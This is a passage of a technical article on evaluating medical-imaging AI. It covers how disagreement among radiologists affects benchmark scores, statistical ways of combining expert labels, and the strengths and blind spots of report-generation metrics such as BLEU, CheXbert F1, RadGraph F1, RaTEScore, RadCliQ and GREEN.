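| Support devices, 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
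| Support devices, all | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

On all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 looks almost as good as the radiologists at recognising cardiomegaly, with an F1 only two points lower. On the 162 X-rays where the panel was unanimous, the F1 gap is 35 points, but only about six of those were positive, so a few X-rays could change the scores a lot. The gap in accuracy varies less. It is seven points where the panel was unanimous and three where it split 3–2.

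The result for support devices is much stronger. On the 345 X-rays where the panel was unanimous, nearly half of them positive, the radiologists led Gemini 3 by 22 points on F1 and 26 on accuracy. Where the panel split 3–2, Gemini 3 was slightly ahead on F1 and slightly behind on accuracy. The F1 gap closed because the radiologists' score fell, while the model's was about the same in both groups.

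This narrowing is an average across findings and models, so it may not hold for a particular finding. For atelectasis, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by nine points of F1 on 3–2 splits and by seven on unanimous cases.

Doubtful labels can also put models in the wrong order. Gemini 3 was clearly better than Gemini 2.5 where the panel was unanimous, but Gemini 2.5 appeared to be better where the panel split 3–2, and an overall ranking combines both sets of results.

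Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 200,000 screening mammograms, but this evidence is weaker because they had no independent reader. They simulated one by drawing answers at random from the same doctors' labels that had produced the reference. The simulated reader therefore always scored 100% where the doctors had agreed.

### What the statistical remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to ask several radiologists and take the majority answer. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 97% of the time and the majority of five 99%. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority of five is right 68% of the time. So majority voting helps least on hard films, where it is most needed. *Learning From Noisy Labels by Regularized Estimation of Annotator Confusion* (2019) also notes that majority voting works poorly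 when there are few annotators or the task is ambiguous.

Hospitals and researchers often use adjudication instead. Two radiologists read each film, and a third decides when they disagree. On a yes/no finding, this gives the same answer as a majority vote of three, provided that the third reader judges independently. If each reader is 90% accurate, the final label is wrong on 2.8% of films. More than a third of those errors are on films that the adjudicator never sees, because the first two readers made the same mistake.

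Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way. An adjudicator with more experience or more time deserves more weight, but the label is still somewhat uncertain. When a benchmark publishes only the final labels, researchers can't tell which cases the adjudicator had to settle.

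Some readers are better than others. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that tries to account for this without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote, and estimates how often each reader misses a finding or reports one that is absent. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to readers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

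The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be present or absent. One reader who is right 90% of the time reports it, and five who are each right 60% of the time do not. The first reader's answer favours presence by 9 to 1. The other five together favour absence by only 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so under this weighting the finding is probably present.

The basic Dawid–Skene model assumes that readers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and that each reader is equally reliable on easy and hard films. Both assumptions are doubtful in radiology. If four of five radiologists habitually ignore tiny effusions, the model will tend to count the fifth's reports of them as false positives. *Learning From Noisy Labels by Regularized Estimation of Annotator Confusion* describes a related method that estimates annotators' skill while training an image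 classifier and can work with a single label per image. This is attractive for routine radiology data, but with so few repeated readings the estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

Dawid and Skene's method can report a probability for each answer, but researchers often keep only the most likely answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, keep the uncertainty. They studied photographs of skin conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had each listed one or more of 419 possible diagnoses. The method uses these lists to generate 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the diagnoses on each case, scores the AI against each set, and averages the results.

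Six dermatologists disagreed about whether the mark in one photograph was a hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels), a melanoma or something else. Two AI models each offered three diagnoses, but only the second model's list included both hemangioma and melanoma, the two most likely conditions. Under one version of the method, the leading diagnosis was on the first model's list in 70% of the simulated truths and on the second model's list in all of them. Under another version, the figures were 52% and 99%.

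In at least a quarter of cases in the dataset, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain, and a model's measured accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible answers were used. Standard evaluation against a single answer usually overestimated performance, whereas in the earlier calculation a faulty reference lowered the score of a perfect AI. Stutz and colleagues had trained their classifiers on dermatologists' opinions combined in the same way as the test answers, so the classifiers may have learned to reproduce that procedure's errors.

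The method requires choosing how much to trust the dermatologists. More trust makes the answers look more certain, and Stutz and colleagues tried a range of values because nobody knows the right one. They note that adding annotators does not guarantee the correct answer if the model of how annotators behave is wrong. The method also cannot easily distinguish disagreement caused by unclear instructions from disagreement caused by a difficult image.

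*The problem with the 'truth'*, on the diagnosis of endometriosis, suggests that if three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently, the label could record the spread of their opinions instead of a forced consensus. This avoids false certainty, but Elangovan and colleagues think such labels cannot separate experts from weak performers when the experts are evenly split.

More opinions cost more money. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 ratings in total can give highly reproducible results if researchers choose the right balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item. For a single finding, five radiologists labeling 200 X-rays would produce 1,000 ratings.

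### Comparing the AI's disagreement with the experts'

Another approach, which needs no combined answer, is used in *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues. It compares how much a model disagrees with individual experts to how much the experts disagree with one another. A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the experts, on average, than they are to each other. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a related agreement ratio based on Cohen's kappa, where a value above 1 means the model does better than the average annotator.

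If radiologists are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, any two disagree on 18% of films. An equally good AI also disagrees with each radiologist on 18%, so the ratio of AI-radiologist disagreement to disagreement between radiologists is 1. A perfect AI disagrees with each radiologist on 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.56. The ratio thus corrects for the limit that a faulty reference puts on the raw score.

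Dividing the AI's rate of disagreement with radiologists by their rate of disagreement with each other does not correct for mistakes the radiologists share. Suppose every radiologist gives the same wrong answer on 5 of 100 films and has a 5% chance of an independent error on each of the other 95. Any two radiologists then disagree on about 9 films. A perfect AI disagrees with each radiologist on 9.75 films on average, so its ratio is 1.08 and it looks slightly worse than a typical radiologist. An AI that repeats the five shared mistakes and gets everything else right has a ratio of 0.53, so it looks better than the perfect AI.

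Daks and colleagues report that on two medical imaging tasks their models exceeded even the best human experts in the data, meaning that the models' answers were closer to the experts' answers than any one expert's were. A model can achieve this partly by learning the usual verdict and avoiding individual lapses. If 60% of radiologists would call a certain kind of film abnormal, a model that always calls it abnormal will match the majority of a random panel of five 68% of the time, while a single radiologist drawn from the same group will match that majority only 54% of the time. The model predicts the panel better whether or not the film is truly abnormal.

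This kind of comparison also requires knowing which expert gave which answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared AI models with individual dermatologists, using a public dataset that did not clearly separate the three dermatologists' diagnoses. Of the 318 cases that all three had considered gradable, the researchers could reconstruct who had said what for only 78. On average, the dermatologists gave more possible diagnoses and were less confident for those 78 than for the rest, so the comparison used an unusually difficult sample.

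### When the majority is wrong

All these methods can fail if experts tend to be wrong together. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested for this with close-up images of skin lesions, many of them diagnosed from a tissue sample. They trained five types of neural network and found 823 images that all five got wrong, compared with no more than about three if the networks' errors had been unrelated.

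Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then examined 190 of the difficult images and 80 easy ones that every network had got right, without knowing the recorded diagnoses. When a majority agreed on a diagnosis, it was correct for 66% of the easy images but only 30% of the difficult ones. A majority agreed on a diagnosis for 14 of the difficult images that showed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and was wrong about all of them.

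The recorded diagnoses could be wrong, but Cino and colleagues traced the source for 254 of the difficult images, and laboratory examination had confirmed 245 of those. Some of the images were blurred, which explains part of the shared failure. Cino and colleagues picked images that the networks got wrong, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how often dermatologists are wrong in practice. It does show that experienced doctors and AI systems can fail on the same images, in which case a majority vote may count the correct answer as an error.

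Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, with the number of images and the share of positives at each level. They consider this essential when even experts score below about 80%. Separate results would reveal part of the problem that Cino and colleagues found, because their dermatologists also agreed less about the difficult images (Fleiss' kappa 0.275) than about the easy ones (0.456).

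But stratification would not reveal a mistake that every expert made. If five radiologists with 90% accuracy made independent errors, all five would be wrong on about one film in 100,000, and a unanimous answer would be close to certain. If a film looks normal to everyone because the tumour sits behind the heart, unanimity is much weaker evidence. Detecting these errors takes information from outside the panel, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

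Separate scores for unanimous and split cases are still more informative than a single average. An AI that does badly on unanimous cases, as Gemini 3 did with support devices, very probably has a real weakness. But if an AI scores about the same as the radiologists on split cases, that shows little about who reads them better. Label-based tests are therefore least informative on the cases where a good second opinion may be most useful.

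### Why free-text reports are harder

These methods all need several people to answer the same question about the same image, but a routine radiology report usually has one author, who chose which questions to answer. Elangovan and colleagues stress that agreement cannot be calculated from a single opinion, and that this is different from 100% agreement. A test set with one report per study therefore cannot be stratified as they recommend unless other radiologists reread the images.

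Even when a study has several reports, there is no obvious way to take a vote, because two radiologists almost never write identical reports. Researchers have to break each report into separate claims and decide which ones correspond. One radiologist may write "bibasal opacities" and another "left lower lobe pneumonia", which overlap but are not the same claim. If a third mentions neither, it is unclear whether to count that as a vote against them. A vote on location may also have no winner, as would have happened with the disputed catheter tip.

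Claims within a report also depend on one another. Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusions, and a radiologist who suspects it may look harder for all three. Counting the three findings separately would overstate how much independent evidence a report contains.

Researchers can reduce the reports to yes/no labels, for example with software that extracts 14 standard findings, but the extraction also makes errors. Suppose the reference report is right about a finding 90% of the time and the software extracts it correctly 95% of the time. If these errors are independent, the extracted reference label is right 86% of the time. A perfect AI whose report goes through the same software would agree with that label about 82% of the time. An AI with 90% accuracy would get about the same score if the extraction were flawless.

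## Metrics that compare labels, entities and relations

Some metrics reduce reports to labels and compare those. Others count shared words or pick out every body part and abnormality that a report mentions, and one combines other metrics to predict how many errors a radiologist would count. All of them treat the reference report as correct, and none uses the image.

In an invented example, two radiologists write different reports on the same chest X-ray, which has a white area at the bottom of the left lung.

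Reference A: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

Reference B: "Left basilar atelectasis. No pneumothorax."

Fluid and a partly collapsed lung base can look alike on an X-ray, and they often occur together, so either radiologist or both could be right.

### Shared words

BLEU, a metric first used for machine translation, measures how much of the candidate's wording also appears in the reference. BLEU-2 multiplies the share of the candidate's single words that appear in the reference by the share of its adjacent word pairs that do, then takes the square root. It also lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

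Suppose an AI system writes a draft identical to reference A, but the test set contains reference B instead. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, three of the draft's six words ("left", "no" and "pneumothorax") and one of its five word pairs appear in B, so BLEU-2 is √(0.50 × 0.20) = 0.32. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarising text, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both reports in the same order, even with other words in between. Here that series has three words, and the F1 is 0.55.

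Both metrics treat "no" like any other word. Compared with reference A, a draft that changes "left" to "right" has a BLEU-2 of 0.71. A draft that drops "no", and so reports a collapsed lung that the radiologist had ruled out, has the same score.

BERTScore allows for differences in wording. A language model converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in context. BERTScore then pairs each word in the candidate with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. Pairing each reference word with the most similar candidate word gives recall, and F1 combines the two. According to the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, comparing "no pneumothorax seen" with "no evidence of collapsed lung" could give a high BERTScore but a low BLEU score. The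 review also warns that BERTScore may reward plausible statements that are wrong. "Left" and "right" appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors are probably similar.

BERTScores from different papers are often not comparable. In *RadEval*, an open-source collection of radiology metrics, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have used different language models, taken vectors from different layers, and only sometimes rescaled the results.

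### CheXbert's 14 labels

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to extract 14 labels from a chest X-ray report. Twelve are abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest), cardiomegaly, lung opacity, lung lesion, edema, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural abnormalities and fracture. The other two are support devices and "no finding". Each label can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned in the report), except "no finding", which can only be positive or blank.

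The model first learned from about 190,000 reports labelled by the CheXpert labeller, an older program that uses hand-written rules. It then learned from 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, along with reworded copies that Smit and colleagues made by translating the reports into German and back. The older program's rules misread some phrases, such as "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", which it took to mean that there was a fracture. A model trained only on the program's labels did not repeat this error.

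On average, CheXbert is almost as accurate as a radiologist at this task. Its average F1 on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports was 0.798, while a radiologist who labelled the same reports scored 0.805 against a second radiologist. This F1 covers negative and uncertain labels as well as positive ones. But its F1 varies by label, from 0.940 for atelectasis and 0.919 for pleural effusion to 0.664 for lung lesion and 0.534 for other pleural abnormalities. The low score for lung lesion matters because the label covers nodules and masses, some of which are cancers.

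To grade a draft, researchers run CheXbert on both reports and reduce the four label values to two, positive and negative. Blank usually counts as negative, so a draft that never mentions pneumothorax matches a reference that rules it out. Uncertain may count as either positive or negative. A draft that reads "possible small left pleural effusion" matches reference A if uncertain counts as positive, but misses the effusion if it counts as negative. *RADAR* (2025), a study of a report-writing model, gives results under both conventions because an earlier model used for comparison had followed a different convention from its own.

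F1 then compares the positive labels across the whole test set. Researchers report it for all 14 labels or for five common ones (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion), using micro- or macro-averaging. *MAIRA-1* (2023), which describes an early Microsoft report-writing model, gives all four combinations, but many papers give fewer. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* found that studies differ in these choices and in whether they use CheXbert or the older labeller.

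The choice of labels can change which model scores higher. Xu and colleagues ran several report-writing models on the findings sections of the MIMIC-CXR test set. With five labels, Libra-7B scored 61.5 out of 100 and CheXagent 60.1. With 14 labels, CheXagent led 55.1 to 53.7.

In the invented case, a draft identical to reference A has an F1 of zero against reference B. The draft's only positive label is pleural effusion, and B's is atelectasis. They agree that there is no pneumothorax, but this doesn't raise the score because F1 counts only positive labels. A draft that puts the effusion on the right instead of the left gets a perfect score against reference A, because none of the 14 labels includes a side. The catheter tip that three radiologists located in three different veins would also get the same label each time, positive for support devices.

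A longer list of labels covers more findings, but any finding not on the list still has no effect on the score. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) also reports an F1 over 55 labels, which a newer program called SRR-BERT extracts.

CheXbert vector similarity is a separate score that has been described in two ways. In one, each report's 14 labels form a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two reports' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) instead uses CheXbert's embeddings, the longer vectors from which the model computes its labels. Embeddings may carry information that the labels lose, such as wording or location, but it is hard to tell why two embeddings are similar.

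### RadGraph's entities and relations

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) takes a more detailed approach, turning each report into a graph of labelled words, called entities, joined by arrows. An entity is either anatomy, such as "lung", or an observation, such as "effusion", and each observation is labelled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Words that describe size or position are also entities.

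The arrows are called relations, and there are three types:

- "Modify" joins a describing word to what it describes, and both must be anatomy or both observations.
- "Located at" joins an observation to a piece of anatomy.
- "Suggestive of" joins one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as when an opacity suggests pneumonia.

Under these rules, reference A has five entities. "Small" and "effusion" are observations labeled present, "left" and "pleural" are anatomy, and "pneumothorax" is an observation labeled absent. The word "no" is not an entity, but the label on "pneumothorax" includes its meaning. There are three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural". Reference B has four entities ("left", "basilar", "atelectasis" and "pneumothorax") and two relations: "left" modifies "basilar", and "atelectasis"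 is located at "basilar".

Three radiologists, each with at least eight years' experience, annotated real reports in this way to train and test software that produces the graphs. One radiologist annotated each of the 500 training reports, which all came from MIMIC-CXR. Another 100 reports, half from MIMIC-CXR and half from Stanford's CheXpert dataset, were each annotated by two radiologists, so Jain and colleagues could measure agreement.

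| | MIMIC-CXR reports | Stanford reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between radiologists, entities | 0.974 | 0.829 |
| Kappa between radiologists, relations | 0.841 | 0.397 |
| Software's F1, entities | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Software's F1, relations | 0.82 | 0.73 |

These radiologists were marking up the same text, not interpreting images, but they still agreed rather poorly about relations in the Stanford reports. Given "bands of coarse linear opacity", one made "bands", "coarse" and "linear" each modify "opacity", while the other linked the words in a chain. The software gives identical sentences identical graphs, but it is weaker on hedged statements. Its F1 for uncertain observations in MIMIC-CXR reports was 0.70, compared with 0.95 between two radiologists.

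RadGraph F1 compares the graphs of two reports. An entity matches if the other report contains the same word with the same label. A relation matches if its type and the entities at both ends match. The metric calculates one F1 for entities and another for relations, then averages the two. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains that a model's overall result is the average over all pairs of reports. CheXbert F1 instead pools labels across the test set before calculating the score.

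### One draft, two references

The draft that is identical to A shares two entities with reference B, "left" and "pneumothorax", so precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4, which gives an entity F1 of 0.44. No relations match, because "left" modifies "pleural" in one report and "basilar" in the other. The relation F1 is therefore 0, and the average of the two F1 scores is 0.22.

The table shows this result and the results for some altered drafts, all calculated as if the software extracted every label and entity correctly. Each CheXbert F1 score covers a single pair of reports, although researchers would not normally calculate it that way.

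| Draft | Reference | BLEU-2 | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph entity F1 | RadGraph relation F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to A | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identical to A | B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| A, with "tiny" for "small" | A | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| A, with "right" for "left" | A | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| A, without the word "no" | A | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
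| A, with "Left basilar atelectasis" added before "No pneumothorax" | A | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| The same longer draft | B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The first draft's RadGraph F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.22 because a different radiologist wrote the reference. Even 0.22 is slightly too high, since half of the matching entities are the word "left", which describes the pleura in one report and the base of the lung in the other.

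Compared with reference A, writing "tiny" instead of "small" lowers the score exactly as much as putting the effusion on the wrong side of the chest, because each change makes one entity and one relation fail to match. Inventing a pneumothorax lowers the score less than either, because "pneumothorax" has no relations in the graph. Yet it is probably the most dangerous of the three changes, as a doctor might put a tube into the patient's chest to release air that isn't there.

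If the film really shows both an effusion and atelectasis, the longer draft is the best report in the table. Against reference A it scores 0.76, barely above the draft with the effusion on the wrong side. CheXbert F1 and BLEU-2 both put it below that draft. The draft that copies A beats it against reference A, by 1.00 to 0.76, but the longer draft wins against reference B, by 0.62 to 0.22, and on the average of the two, by 0.69 to 0.61. (These figures count the two uses of "left" separately. A program that merged them would score the longer draft about 0.03 higher.)

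### Several scores called RadGraph F1

Besides the averaged score, RadGraph F1 has three other versions, called Simple, Partial and Complete. Simple compares entities and their labels and ignores relations. Partial also checks whether each entity has a relation leading from it, and Complete checks where that relation leads and what type it is. The draft identical to A, compared with reference B, scores 0.44 on Simple and Partial and 0.22 on Complete. The draft with "tiny", the draft with "right" and the draft missing "no" each score exactly 0.80 on all three versions.

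Different versions can give very different scores on real reports. Xu and colleagues scored CheXagent's findings sections on MIMIC-CXR with three versions of RadGraph F1 and got 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4 out of 100. They think the averaged version may overstate how well complicated reports match. The invented pneumothorax, which gets 0.90 from that version, is a simple example.

The software that extracts the graphs has changed too. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a later model called RadGraph-XL and reports the Partial variant. The 2026 study that used 55 labels trained its model on the average of Simple, Partial and Complete, but evaluated it with a different RadGraph score. RadGraph F1 scores from different papers therefore can't be compared reliably unless each paper specifies the variant and the software.

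### RaTEScore and synonyms

RadGraph F1 requires the same words, so "enlarged heart" does not match "cardiomegaly". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, tried to fix this by comparing meanings. Their software first extracts entities of five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and abnormalities or diseases that the report rules out. A second model, trained on medical terms and their definitions, converts each entity's name into a vector, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" end up close together. Each entity in the candidate is then paired with the reference entity whose vector is most similar:

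similarity = cosine of the two vectors, multiplied by a penalty p if the types differ

The penalty accounts for negation. "Pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" contain the same name, with a cosine of 1, but their types differ, so the similarity drops to p. RaTEScore then takes a weighted average over the candidate's entities, repeats the calculation starting from the reference, and combines the two results as in F1. The weights depend on the types of the paired entities, so a match between two abnormalities can count for more than one between two normal findings, because readers tend to assume a body part is normal unless the report says otherwise.

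Zhao and colleagues fitted RaTEScore's penalty and weights to a small set of radiologists' ratings. The weights are a crude measure of importance, because a pneumothorax and a trivial scar can both count as abnormalities and get the same weight. None of the five entity types covers uncertain findings, so "possible effusion" has to count as either present or ruled out. Unlike CheXbert and RadGraph, though, RaTEScore was designed for many kinds of scan, and its training sentences cover nine imaging methods.

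### RadCliQ, a prediction of error counts

RadCliQ (Radiology Report Clinical Quality) combines other metrics to estimate how many errors radiologists would count in a report. Its developers fitted it to radiologists' counts from ReXVal, a dataset that Yu and colleagues later released. For each of 50 MIMIC-CXR studies, they searched the training reports for the closest match to the reference report according to each of four metrics (BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph F1), which gave 200 pairs of candidate and reference reports. Six radiologists then counted the errors in each candidate, treating the reference as correct. Radiologists had written all the candidates about other patients, although the dataset's description calls them "generated".

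The first version of RadCliQ, from 2022, uses only BLEU and RadGraph F1. It standardises each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then applies a formula from linear regression:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × standardised BLEU − 0.526 × standardised RadGraph F1

The formula predicts 1.64 errors for a report with average scores on both metrics, 0.56 for one that is a standard deviation above average on both, and 2.73 for one that is a standard deviation below on both. It can give impossible negative values, such as −0.53 errors for a report two standard deviations above average on both.

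The regression accounted for about 42% of the variation in the error counts (R² = 0.423). This was measured on the same 200 pairs used to fit it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new reports. Yu and colleagues also caution that their candidates are all fairly close to the references, and that the dataset may not represent drafts that differ a lot. The regression predicts the total number of errors, which counts a harmless error as much as a dangerous one.

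Later versions of RadCliQ are different, and the papers do not fully agree about how. The developers' May 2023 code release (rajpurkarlab, 2023) switched the calculation to RadCliQ-v1. Xu and colleagues, citing the journal article that followed the 2022 preprint, list the inputs as BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph F1. *MAIRA-1* uses v0 and describes it as a regression on BLEU and RadGraph F1, as in the preprint. But *ReXamine-Global* (2024), a study of how metrics respond to different writing styles, lists BERTScore and CheXbert vector similarity among the inputs to both v0 and v1. A score labelled "RadCliQ-v0" could therefore refer to either formula, and the coefficients above should not be used to interpret v1.

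The direction of the score can also differ. *ReXrank* (2024), the paper on the public leaderboard, reports 1/RadCliQ-v1, so higher is better. *RADAR* keeps the usual direction, where lower is better, and lists a RadCliQ-v0 of 3.10 for MAIRA-1 and 2.64 for its successor, MAIRA-2. This difference is better treated as a relative score than as half an error fewer per report, because the radiologists in ReXVal counted errors in impressions, while the MAIRA models write findings sections, which are usually longer.

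### What the scores leave out

The metrics lose different parts of a report's meaning.

| Metric | Finding outside a fixed list | Synonyms | Wrong side | Clinical importance | True finding that the reference omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Counts as words | Treated as errors | Costs a word or two | Ignored | Penalised |
| BERTScore | Counts as words | Partly recognised | Probably a small penalty | Ignored | Penalised |
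| CheXbert F1 | Ignored | Recognised for the 14 labels | Ignored | Ignored | Penalised if it has a label, otherwise ignored |
| RadGraph F1 | Counts if the software extracts it | Treated as errors | Costs an entity and its relations | Ignored | Penalised |
| RaTEScore | Counts if the software extracts it | Mostly recognised | Probably a small penalty | Weighted by type of entity only | Penalised |
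| RadCliQ | Depends on its inputs | Depends on its inputs | Depends on its inputs | Ignored | Usually penalised |

A fixed list of labels can leave out an urgent finding. Free air under the diaphragm often means that the stomach or bowel has a hole, and the patient may need an operation that day. Free air is not among CheXbert's 14 labels, so missing it doesn't lower a draft's CheXbert F1. The omission would lower RadGraph F1, but it would count only as a few missing entities among dozens.

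Better software could reduce several of these problems. A longer list would cover free air, a larger vocabulary would include more synonyms, and a label for each side of the chest would catch the misplaced effusion. No such improvement would help when the AI's report includes a true finding that the reference omits, because the metrics would still compare only the two texts.

Because the metrics measure different things, they can rank the same models in very different orders. When Xu and colleagues compared six models on MIMIC-CXR findings sections, CheXagent had the highest RadGraph F1 (26.8) but the lowest BERTScore (39.0). CheXpert-Plus had the highest BERTScore (54.2). A claim that one model writes better reports than another may therefore depend on which metric the developers chose.

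## Error categories, severity weights and language-model judges

Most of the metrics described so far penalise dangerous and harmless errors equally. A metric can distinguish them only if someone decides which errors matter and by how much. Radiologists already classify errors for teaching and quality control, and several newer metrics are partly based on their schemes. These metrics use a language-model judge to compare the two reports and list or count the differences.

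### How radiologists classify their own errors

Radiologists commonly separate perceptual errors, where they fail to see a visible abnormality, from interpretive ones, where they see it but misunderstand it. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total.

*Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014) sorts errors into finer groups. Its data, which Brady summarises, came from 1,269 errors that radiologists at a US Army medical centre had reviewed at problem case conferences over eight years. In 42%, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. In 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others, and in 7% the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a scan. Only 9% were faulty reasoning, where the radiologist saw the abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause. Conference cases are not a random sample, and a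 striking miss may be more likely to reach a conference than a debatable interpretation.

These groups mostly describe causes, which a grader can't determine by comparing two texts. Interpretive errors are easier to recognise, because both reports mention something in the same place, but they are hard to count. If the reference says "left lower lobe pneumonia" and the draft says "left lower lobe atelectasis", a grader could record one error, a wrong diagnosis, or two, a missed pneumonia and an invented atelectasis.

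RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) peer-review programme, grades how excusable an error was. A radiologist who looks at a patient's earlier scan while reading a new one also grades the earlier report. On the original scale, 1 meant agreement, 2 meant an error in a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually make, 3 meant an error in one they should usually make, and 4 meant an error in one they should almost always make. On the current scale, given in ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an error in a diagnosis that radiologists should make most of the time. An "a" after the 2 or 3 means that the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant, and a "b" means that it is likely to be.

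The letter is more useful than the number for grading AI drafts, because an obvious miss can be harmless (3a) and an understandable one dangerous (2b). The older scale blurred the difference between how obvious a miss was and how much it mattered. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) followed the usual practice of calling every 3 or 4 a "clinically significant discrepancy". The only report in their study scored 4 had missed gallstones, which often cause no trouble.

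Ten radiologists at a Canadian outpatient practice reviewed 1,705 reports for that study and gave 0.6% of them a score of 3 or 4. Other studies using RADPEER scores found rates of 0.2% to 0.8%. These are far below the 26–32% rates of major disagreement at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the radiologists could not see the first report. RADPEER reviewers see it, and they may skip complex cases when busy. O'Keeffe and colleagues assigned cases at random to prevent this, but their reviewers still did not review 24% of them. They also cite a study in which some reports had received a 1 despite written criticisms that justified a 2.

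The grades are unreliable. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 radiologists graded the same 25 disputed cases, each with a description of the discrepancy. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.11, or 0.20 after the researchers merged the grades into two groups. In 20 of the cases, at least one radiologist judged that there was no discrepancy. In *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2020), Larson, Broder and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown score-based review to be a valid measure of a radiologist's performance, and they prefer group discussion of cases.

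Another scheme grades findings instead of errors. *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (2014), from an American College of Radiology (ACR) working group, has three tiers for findings that the radiologist must communicate within minutes, hours or days. The ACR's *Communication of Actionable Information* lists an unexpected bowel obstruction as an example in the hours tier and a suspected cancer in the days tier. A tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs, can kill quickly and belongs in the minutes tier.

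A finding's urgency is an imperfect guide to the harm an error causes. A suspected lung cancer can wait a few days once the radiologist reports it, but if it is missed, it may grow for a year before anyone looks again. A metric that uses urgency tiers directly as severity weights may therefore give missed cancers too little weight.

### The six ReXVal categories

The six radiologists who annotated ReXVal sorted errors into six categories based on how the candidate report differed from the reference, and counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in each. The examples below are invented, and some radiologists would mark them differently.

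| Category | Probably significant | Probably insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | Reports a pneumothorax that the reference does not mention | Adds mild wear in the spine |
| Omitted finding | Leaves out a new lung mass | Leaves out an old, healed rib fracture |
| Wrong location | Puts a large effusion on the wrong side | Says "lateral" for "apical" within the same lobe |
| Wrong severity | Calls a large pneumothorax small | Calls a small effusion tiny |
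| Comparison that the reference does not make | Says a mass has shrunk since the last scan | Says the heart size is unchanged |
| Omitted comparison | Leaves out that an effusion has grown | Leaves out that surgical clips have not moved |

None of the categories covers a wrong diagnosis, so writing "atelectasis" where the report should say "pneumonia" probably counts as two errors, a false finding and an omission. The categories also don't cover misplaced certainty, as when a draft changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

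### GREEN, RadFact and FineRadScore

GREEN applies the ReXVal categories automatically. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and list the matched findings and the errors in each category, significant and insignificant. They then trained a much smaller model to produce the same kind of analysis, so that hospitals could run it without sending reports to an outside company. The score is:

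GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If nothing matches, the score is 0. A draft with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.80, and adding five insignificant errors would not change the score. All significant errors count equally, so a draft that matches nine findings but misses a tension pneumothorax scores 0.90, while a draft with one matched finding and one borderline error scores 0.50 if the judge rates the error as significant.

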